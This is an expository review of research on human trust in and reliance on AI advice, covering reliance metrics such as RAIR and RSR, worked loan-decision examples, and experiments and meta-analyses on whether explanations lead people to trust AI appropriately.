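*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be another person or a machine. A person is vulnerable if they stand to lose something when the agent fails, so this definition doesn't apply to a machine that nobody depends on.

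Earlier researchers defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to take a risk, or as the act of taking it. Lee and See separate these with a framework from psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a radiologist may believe that a program has been right about most scans, feel confident in it (trust), plan to use it tomorrow, and then accept its output for a particular patient (reliance).

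Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but don't have time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a clerk whose employer requires her to follow a credit score relies on it even if she thinks it is worthless.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call a model trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it can keep that contract, which can be any behaviour the user expects of it. A model may keep one contract, such as being accurate, and break another, such as not discriminating by race. They quote a researcher who was sure his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure it would crash on long ones, so asking him for a single level of trust in the program would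 make little sense.

People can also trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first failure misuse and the second disuse.

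Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It doesn't require trust, since a doctor who distrusts a model and checks every output with a further test may accept only the correct ones. The right amount of trust doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance either. A doctor who correctly believes that a model is right about 90% of scans, and therefore accepts every output, also accepts all of its errors.

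Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between a person's trust and a system's capability, from resolution, how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a model is right about 90% of clear scans and 60% of blurred ones, and a radiologist sees equally many of each. If she expects it to be right about 76% of the clear scans and 74% of the blurred ones, her average expectation of 75% matches the model's overall accuracy. Her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but its resolution is poor, so she will rely on the model too much for blurred scans and too little for clear ones. Trust can also be more specific, for instance if it distinguishes between a program's functions or falls when a new scanner makes the program less accurate.

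### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the trust would change if somebody changed the model's ability to keep the contract. They give the example of a program with an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and accurate models, so a user who judges by the interface will often trust a good model. But the user would trust the model just as much if it got worse behind the same interface, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. The user may not be harmed until a faulty update.

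This definition is stricter than the usual one for trust between people, which sociologists call justified if the other person did not betray it. Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust by its cause, because trust can turn out well by luck. They treat distrust in the same way. If a model can't fulfill a contract, the developer should want users to distrust it in that respect, since they can then still use it for other things. An explanation is therefore useful if it lowers users' trust in a model that can't do what they expect of it.

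Warranted trust can have an intrinsic or an extrinsic source. The intrinsic source is the model's reasoning. A user gains intrinsic trust if she understands how the model actually reaches its decisions and this matches her prior idea of good reasoning. A patient may trust a doctor in this way because the doctor cites respectable studies, even if the patient couldn't follow them. Understanding alone is not enough, because a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a medical diagnosis without knowing whether the branches are right.

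Extrinsic trust comes from a model's behaviour, just as a patient may trust a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can come from experts who have examined the model, its record in use, or a test set of cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. For a test set to justify that trust, its cases must resemble those in which people will use the model, its labels must be correct, and the score must measure whether the model upholds the contract in question. The COVID-19 networks had good test records but did much worse at new hospitals because their test cases did not meet the first condition.

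Post-hoc explanations are meant to produce intrinsic trust. An unfaithful explanation can't show how the model reaches its decisions, so any trust it produces comes from something other than the model's reasoning. Even when an explanation is faithful, users can misjudge the model if their prior idea of good reasoning is wrong. In the diabetes research, a specialist who expected a good network to look mainly at beta cells might have trusted the best network less than a worse one that did. A match between a model's reasoning and the user's priors is therefore evidence of trustworthiness to the extent that the priors are good, and Jacovi and colleagues assume too much when they write that a model with such a match is more trustworthy.

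They also argue that an explanation can make a model more trustworthy without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of salaried loan applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals the pattern, a loan officer can use the model for salaried applicants only. The model has not changed, so it would be more accurate to say that the officer's knowledge of it has improved. She could also have learned this from a test that reported accuracy separately for each group, without any explanation of individual decisions.

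### Asking people

The most direct way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. The Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system", which users rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers who want a single score subtract those ratings from 8 before averaging, which turns a 2 for wariness into a 6 for trust. Körber's later Trust in Automation scale has 19 statements, such as "I trust the system", rated from 1 to 5. Its subscales also cover the system's reliability and predictability, the intentions of its developers, and the user's general tendency to trust machines. This last subscale concerns the user more than the system, so two people can get different totals for the same experience with the same model.

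Such scales are easy to administer, and asking people about trust is reasonable if trust is an attitude, but their answers are not a record of what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how often participants followed an AI system's advice with their answers to a questionnaire about trust and their intention to rely on the system. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in behaviour. Reported reliance was higher among participants who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

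People can even behave in the opposite way to what their questionnaire answers suggest. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman on complacency about automation. When an automated system's reliability was constant, participants whose answers suggested that they were complacent detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected only 18.7%. This may be because people who are inclined to trust are also better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, a possibility that Lee and See think deserves further research.

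A single trust score also doesn't reveal whether the trust is warranted. For this, Jacovi and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by damaging it, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

The difference between people's trust in an accurate model and their trust in a damaged one indicates how much of the trust was warranted. An experimenter could evaluate explanations by measuring this difference with and without them. Suppose that, without explanations, people give the accurate model an average rating of 5.0 and the damaged one 4.0. With explanations, they give the two models 6.0 and 5.8. The explanations have raised trust in both models but reduced the difference from 1.0 to 0.2, so people's trust now depends less on how good the model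 is.

People can adjust their trust only if they have a chance to notice the change, whether from the outcomes, the explanations or a published test result. Without any of these, a constant trust score reflects a lack of information rather than poor judgement. Trust can also move in the right direction but by much too little. Jacovi and colleagues themselves consider methods for evaluating warranted trust underdeveloped.

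### Counting decisions

Most measures of reliance require knowing what the person would have decided without the AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023, *Knowing About Knowing*) first asked participants in a logical reasoning experiment to choose one of four answers by themselves. They then showed the AI's answer, in some conditions with an explanation, and let participants change their choice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree, because the person may be following their own judgement.

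Two simple measures ignore whether the advice was right:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switching rate = changes to the AI's answer / cases in which the first answer differed from the advice

The agreement rate can be high because the person and the AI often reach the same conclusion independently. The switching rate avoids this problem by counting only the cases in which they initially disagreed.

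When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI says 60%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. Because the formula uses absolute values, she would also get 0.25 if she moved away from the advice to 10%. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it doesn't measure whether moving towards the advice was a good idea.

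Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take correctness into account and use two ratios instead of one:

RAIR = cases in which the person changes a wrong answer to the AI's right one / cases in which the first answer is wrong and the AI is right

RSR = cases in which the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice / cases in which the first answer is right and the AI is wrong

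RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. A person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never follows it has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Someone who perfectly distinguishes good advice from bad gets 1 for both.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI's advice, and never changes her first answer when the AI agrees with it. Her first answer and the advice are both right in 50 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 30 cases, and only she is right in the remaining 10. She would get 60 right on her own, and the AI would get 80.

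Without explanations, she adopts the AI's correct advice in 18 of the 30 cases and keeps her own correct answer in 7 of the 10, so she gets 50 + 18 + 7 = 75 right. With explanations, the counts are 24 and 3, and she gets 77 right.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 75% | 77% |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 91% |
| Switching rate | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| RAIR | 0.6 | 0.8 |
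| RSR | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Accepts right advice that conflicts with her answer | 60% | 80% |
| Accepts wrong advice that conflicts with her answer | 30% | 70% |
| Gap between these two rates | 30 points | 10 points |

With explanations, the user accepts more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Her accuracy rises because, when she and the AI disagree, the AI is right three times as often as she is. But the gap between how often she accepts right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice shows that she has become worse at telling them apart. A developer who looked only at accuracy, agreement or switching would miss this and call the explanations a success.

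One can calculate how much of her accuracy comes from following the AI more often. If she accepted a share p of the conflicting advice at random, she would expect to get

50 + 30p + 10(1 − p) = 60 + 20p

decisions right. With her switching rates of 52.5% and 77.5%, this gives 70.5 and 75.5. Her real results are 75 and 77, so her ability to choose among the AI's suggestions adds 4.5 right decisions without explanations and only 1.5 with them.

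With a weaker AI, explanations would make her less accurate. Suppose the AI alone were right in 20 cases, she alone were right in another 20, and her RAIR and RSR were the same as before. She would get 50 + 12 + 14 = 76 cases right without explanations and 50 + 16 + 6 = 72 with them. The effect of explanations on accuracy can therefore reverse when the mix of cases changes, even if people treat right and wrong advice just as before.

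In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but the study found no evidence that they helped participants distinguish correct from incorrect advice. The two ratios, RAIR and RSR, can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a higher RAIR and a lower RSR for explanations with examples, while *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the reverse for explanations shown with confidence scores.

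The loan officer does worse than the AI alone in both conditions. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count a pair of ratios as appropriate reliance if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The AI alone gets 80 decisions right, so she must get more than 80 right with its help, which requires 30 · RAIR + 10 · RSR to exceed 30. The sum is 25 without explanations and 27 with them. If she matched her better figure from each condition, adopting the AI's right answer 24 times and keeping her own 7 times, she would get 81 right and just meet the standard. She could get at most 90 right, because she and the AI are both wrong in ten cases.

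If she always followed the AI, she would make 80 right decisions, more than she achieved either way. This is her most accurate policy if she can't tell which conflicts the AI will get wrong, but it gives her an RSR of 0 and counts as overreliance in all ten cases where she was right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation, and they separate how often people follow advice from how well they can tell good advice from bad. The example supports them because the usual definition judges each decision by an answer the person didn't have, and so can count a sensible policy as a failure. Overreliance in this sense describes an outcome, and blaming the person for it requires further evidence.

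The ratios can also be imprecise in practice because they may be calculated from few cases. If the officer's ten cases were a random sample, keeping 7 of 10 right answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The cases also differ between participants. A skilled person makes few initial mistakes, mostly on hard questions, so her RAIR comes from fewer and harder cases than a beginner's.

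### What researchers have measured

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. They screened 729 search results from two databases, kept 22 studies, and found three views of appropriate reliance in them.

Ten studies took the "traditional" view and measured whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, regardless of their first answers. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues and used the two ratios. The remaining two took the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues and assessed whether the AI's influence on a person was beneficial or harmful. This view classifies all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision.

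The views differ on the ten cases in which the loan officer and the AI were both wrong. On the traditional view, she over-relied on the AI because her final decision matched its wrong advice. The appropriateness view leaves these cases out because the AI may have had no effect on her. The dominance view counts them as detrimental reliance.

Such choices greatly affect the results. Without explanations, the officer gave up a right answer for wrong advice three times. One can divide this by the 10 cases in which only she was right, and get an overreliance rate of 30%. Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all the cases with initial disagreement, which gives 3/40, or 7.5%. If one instead counts every wrong piece of advice that her final decision matched, the rate is 13/20, or 65%. A reader who compares the overreliance rates of two experiments therefore has to check the formulas first.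 (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down.)

The most common measure in the 22 studies was plain accuracy, which 16 reported. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Twenty also collected subjective ratings, such as confidence or trust. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, and that researchers haven't yet agreed on measures that do.

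The interventions in these studies had mixed effects on appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis count seven positive results, five negative ones and six without a clear effect. Making people think harder before they accept advice and offering a second opinion had positive results, while common kinds of explanation had no clear effect. The count does not reliably rank the interventions, because it weights large and small studies equally and the studies used different tasks and measures.

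In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly recruited online. The average study had about 309 participants. In almost half of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI.

### Proxy tasks and simulated AI

Researchers often replace the decision they care about with a proxy task that ordinary people can do in a few minutes. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants identified birds, solved mazes or judged hotel reviews. Such tasks are cheap and have known answers, so researchers can compute every measure in the loan example. In a study of real loans, they would have to wait years to learn who repaid, and would never learn whether the rejected applicants would have.

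Jacovi and colleagues argue that many proxy tasks don't measure trust, because participants risk nothing by relying on the AI, or already know the answer and don't need its help. They examined seven text datasets from a benchmark for explanations, asking whether each task takes a person considerable effort and whether a mistake could do harm. Only two or three qualified, including one that involves finding out from a medical article whether a treatment worked. They measured effort only roughly, by the length of the text, and they accept that an easy task can also require trust if the stakes are high.

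Low stakes can distort measures of behaviour as well. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju paid participants a bonus of £0.05 for each correct decision, on top of an hourly wage. Someone who accepts advice without checking it when only five pence is at stake might check carefully before refusing a loan. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them, so a proxy task may exaggerate overreliance. But a radiologist with a long queue of scans also has reason to save effort, though she may notice errors that a novice would miss. It is therefore hard to say in advance whether a proxy task will overestimate or underestimate overreliance in a hospital.

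In some proxy tasks, people predict the model's output instead of making the decision. This measures whether they can anticipate the model, which Jacovi and colleagues consider the purpose of trust. But a person can correctly predict that a model will call a scan healthy without knowing whether the patient is healthy. These tasks are useful for measuring understanding, but they are a poor substitute for measuring what people do with a model's advice.

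The experimental procedure can also change behaviour. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju describe research by Buçinca and colleagues on ways of making people think before they accept advice, such as having them decide first and then update their decision. These methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But most researchers also have people decide first in order to measure reliance, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review used such a procedure. In an office where the AI's recommendation appears on screen with the application, overreliance may be worse than these experiments suggest.

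With a simulated AI, researchers decide what advice to show and when it will be wrong. This lets them give every participant the same number of errors, or change only the accuracy, as the three-step test for warranted trust requires. But a real model's errors usually follow a pattern. If it fails on blurred scans, users can learn to be careful with those, whereas errors that an experimenter distributes at random have no pattern to learn. An experimenter can also make errors so obvious that participants reject them more easily than they would a real model's plausible mistakes.

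A simulated AI is least suitable for testing explanations because it performs no computation that an explanation could describe faithfully. A similar problem can arise when the explanation comes from a separate system. In one condition of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the researchers gave ChatGPT a review's label, genuine or deceptive, and had it explain the label in fewer than 50 words. Such text is useful for studying how people react to plausible reasons. But if it makes them trust the advice more, that is not because they have seen how the model that gave the advice reached its decision.

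## Whether explanations produce warranted trust

Developers who show explanations to users often rely on an argument like this one, whether or not they spell it out:

1. An explanation informs people about the model.
2. People can judge whether the reasons it gives are good.
3. They trust the model more if the reasons are good and less if the reasons are bad.
4. Their trust is therefore warranted, since it would fall if the model were worse.

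If any of the first three steps fails, people's trust depends on something other than the quality of the model. A heatmap may misinform a radiologist, for example, or she may see that it marks the wrong region and accept the model's output anyway because she has forty more scans to read. Researchers have tested each step on users, mostly by comparing people who see only a model's advice with people who also see an explanation of it.

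### Whether explanations inform people

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the first premise in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) by giving some people explanations that contained no information. Their 30 participants used a prototype program that gave nutrition advice. One group received no explanation, one received real explanations, and one received "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but no content. Participants reported similar levels of trust after placebic and real explanations. With about ten people per group, the experiment can't establish that the levels were equal, but it suggests that people may respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content.

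In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested misleading explanations of their model for bail decisions, which used race and gender. They built simple sets of rules that closely matched the model's outputs but mentioned only acceptable features. People with legal knowledge who saw these rules were much more likely to trust the model than those who saw rules that mentioned race and gender.

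This is the reverse of ProPublica's mistake about COMPAS, because the rules left out race although the model used it. Given what they had read, the participants judged the reasons sensibly and adjusted their trust in the right direction. Only the first premise failed, and the close match between the rules and the model's outputs did not prevent that.

Standard explanation methods can also leave people with a false sense of understanding. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and decided again. One group saw only the advice. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change in the application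 that would reverse the prediction. Of these four groups, one used a dashboard, one used a scripted chat, one used a scripted chat that steered people back to the features they had relied on themselves, and one could ask an agent based on a language model any question.

People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the system as more understandable and predictable than did people who saw only the advice. To measure understanding more objectively, He and colleagues compared the three features each participant named as most important to the decision with SHAP's ranking. People who had talked to the language-model agent did significantly worse on this measure than the other three groups with explanations. The measure is indirect, because a participant may know that the model relies on income and still prefer to decide by credit history. Still, the result does not support the idea that a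 more fluent conversation teaches people more about the model. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

### Whether people can judge the reasons

To judge a model by its explanations, people have to distinguish a poor reason for a prediction from a reason the model didn't use. A heatmap that marks a patient's shoulder instead of the lungs shows a poor reason for diagnosing pneumonia. If the heatmap marks the lungs, the reason is a good one, but the model may have relied on something else.

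Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether explanations produce warranted trust, with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants looked at images for three tasks: telling male from female monarch butterflies, telling monarchs from a similar species, and telling two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays. Each image came with a heatmap that marked either the relevant part or an irrelevant one, and with a faithfulness score that was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. The researchers explained how to interpret the score, which represented the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation and the model agree. They had invented the models, heatmaps and scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants then rated how strongly they would recommend or reject each model, on a scale from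 −2 to 2.

Doctors trusted the X-ray models much more when the heatmap marked the right part of the lung, by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high and 1.11 points when it was low. A heatmap with a low score shows almost nothing about what the model relied on, so its agreement with anatomy should hardly have affected their trust. One doctor called the heatmaps "more important than any F value stats", where "F value" is the faithfulness score. Students who had just learned to tell male butterflies from female ones reacted in much the same way, so the effect doesn't require years of training.

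Han and colleagues also conclude that people base their trust on faithfulness when they lack the relevant knowledge, but the evidence is thin, since the effect was significant in only one of four comparisons. (They print a significance threshold of 0.0001, but their formula, 0.05/36, gives about 0.0014. The printed threshold would also exclude several results for experts.) The experiment was easier than real life in one respect, because heatmaps in hospitals rarely come with a faithfulness score.

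Experts do better when they can compare an explanation with the question itself. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems based on language models. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. When a team's first answer was right, the team switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases.

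These results are far better than those of the loan experiment, and they suggest that knowledge and practice help people use AI advice well. They provide less evidence about explanations, because every team had them. An experienced player who coded the teams' discussions attributed 54.8% of the revised answers to agreement between the AI teammates, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, and 4.4% to the explanations.

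The researchers also measured 57 features of each explanation and compared the features that predicted whether the AI was right with those that predicted whether people chose its answer. A language model rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question, and this rating predicted correct answers with 76% accuracy. People's choices were easier to predict from surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or resembled the question in meaning (66%). Only one feature, whether the explanation cited specific evidence, was among the six best predictors of both. So the players partly judged explanations by features that poorly predicted whether the answer was right. These are correlations from real games, and an AI that cites evidence may also have had an easier question.

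### Whether trust follows the quality of the advice

The third premise holds only if explanations raise people's reliance on right advice and lower it on wrong advice; a change in trust alone isn't enough. The loan experiment by He and colleagues measured both with two ratios. RAIR is how often people replace their own wrong answer with the AI's right one, and RSR is how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice.

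| Measure | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Steered chat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group without, but accuracy did not differ significantly. RAIR was significantly higher only with the scripted chat. RSR fell in every group with explanations and fell furthest with the language-model agent, whose users kept a right answer against wrong advice about one time in nine. The ratios are rough, because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applications and each participant's RSR therefore rests on at most three decisions, but the drop is large and appears in all four groups. Participants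 with the agent also spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the advice, and still did worse than the AI alone.

Persuasive explanations can make this problem worse. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), which reports an experiment with 136 people, describes how a "good" explanation of a wrong prediction can lead people to over-rely on the AI and do worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations for a prediction were. The explanations appeared to raise average reliance without meaningfully improving people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they had persuasive explanations than when they had a neutral explanation or the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations also made response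 times longer and more variable, so people do not seem to have simply skipped them.

If a program's explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, readers can't use them to decide which answers to trust, however carefully they read. This is a particular problem for language models, because training one to write more convincing explanations may also make its explanations of wrong answers more convincing.

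### Average effects

Experiments differ so much in their tasks, models and participants that it helps to look at averages across them. Researchers have combined results on trust, performance, and whether people and AI together outperform either alone.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. This means that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but weak in the main text, which is correct on the scale they cite. An estimated 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance.

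The correlation doesn't show how much of the trust was warranted, because it would be positive even if explanations raised trust in good and bad models equally. Atf and Lewis state that their definition of trust includes both trust that people form with all the relevant information and trust that a developer instils by presenting selected information. Only the first kind has much chance of being warranted, and a single coefficient can't separate the two.

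Performance is closer to what a hospital or a bank cares about. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on tasks where people choose between given options and one is correct. It expresses each result as a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation.

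Compared with no help at all, an AI with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants). Most of this improvement comes from the AI's predictions. Compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, the improvement was 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). Individual accuracy in the loan experiment had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 there would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred.

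Even this may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, such as from poorly documented random assignment, excluded participants or selectively reported results. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in the four experiments with a high risk, 0.11 in the 12 with some concerns, and 0.05 in the 17 with a low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. Without the four high-risk experiments, the average benefit is 0.07 and no longer significant (p = .06). Haag's low-risk category is also rather generous, as it includes experiments whose only flaw was the lack of a published plan. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, with estimates of 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

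People can also become slightly more accurate by following a fairly accurate AI more often, as the loan officer with 100 decisions did. Haag's data contain only accuracy, so they can't show how much of the gain came from following the AI more often.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse, although people did better with an AI than without one. Whether the AI gave explanations had no significant effect on the result. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing the AI's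 mistakes.

### Answers that people can check

Even if their average effect is near zero, explanations could help in some tasks and harm in others. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looked for cases where they help, using tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations was no better than just showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

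In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check, but not when the maze was easy, since people could then solve it themselves with little effort. Explanations that were harder to understand helped less. A higher reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

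Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by costs and benefits: people decide, not always consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. In a simplified version, a person checks the advice if

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × gain from correcting it

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and a right answer earns a bonus of five pence, as in the reasoning experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju. Checking is then worth one penny on average, or four seconds to someone who values their time at £9 an hour. If checking takes a minute, it is sensible to accept the advice without checking. An explanation that cuts the time to 30 seconds doesn't change that, because the check would have to take less than four seconds to be worthwhile. On this view, much of the overreliance in experiments is a reasonable response to low stakes and slow checks, and explanations change behaviour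 only if they save a lot of effort.

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify whether the AI's answer is correct, and that few explanations do. This explains the contrast between the reviews and the mazes. If a program highlights the word "refreshing" in a beer review, the reader learns which word counted as positive but still has to read the review to find out whether the reviewer liked the beer. With a marked route through a maze, anyone can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit, which is quicker than searching for a route.

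The account also fits an experiment on language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) first observed 16 people using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. These people looked for sources and took contradictions as a sign of unreliability. In a preregistered experiment, 308 participants then answered difficult questions with the help of prepared responses from an invented model, "Theta". The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether an explanation supported it, and whether they included links to sources.

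Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied on the wrong answer less than when there was no explanation. Sources and contradictions both give readers something to check. The result for contradictions is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained any. The language models produced these contradictions by chance, so those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

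Kim and colleagues note that such explanations are arguments that an answer is correct and do not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it. They are therefore weak evidence about the model, but they can be useful. If a language model guesses the solution to an equation and then invents a derivation, the derivation is unfaithful, but a reader who verifies every line can still be sure that the solution is right.

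### When language-model explanations help

The same kind of explanation can be much more useful for one task than for another. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' explanations on visual puzzles and LSAT questions, with students who were paid for each correct answer. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from the pattern.

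In the first experiment, explanations made students more confident without making them more accurate. The 27 students solved puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, which was either a written reason or a heatmap. Their confidence at the same stages, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81.

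The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. Each student solved ten problems, and the AI answered six of them correctly. The table gives the results for four kinds of help. "Recovery" is the share of the AI's errors for which the student rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

| Help | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: recovery | LSAT: accuracy | LSAT: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
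| AI's answer only | 53.5% | – | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 57.0% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | – | – | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities for each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when they had a written explanation and from 37.5% when they saw its probabilities. The first version of the paper presented this as strong evidence that explanations hide errors, but a revision from August 2026 calls the differences in recovery across conditions not statistically significant (p = .055). Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy on the puzzles either. The difference in recovery is still worth testing again with more than 20 people per group.

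The LSAT results are the best evidence here that written explanations can help people judge advice. Students who saw explanations from the language model followed the AI in 89.2% of cases when it was right, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only its answer, and they also recovered from more of its errors. They were 72.5% accurate, well above the AI's 60%. No group worked without an AI, so the experiment can't show whether they also did better than students would alone. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery is significant by itself.

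Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. This agrees with Fok and Weld's account, because a flawed argument about a passage is easy to check against the passage. But the two experiments also differed in the models used, the quality of the explanations, and the usefulness of the probabilities. On the LSAT questions, the language model often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities were a poor warning of errors. The experiments can't isolate which of these differences mattered.

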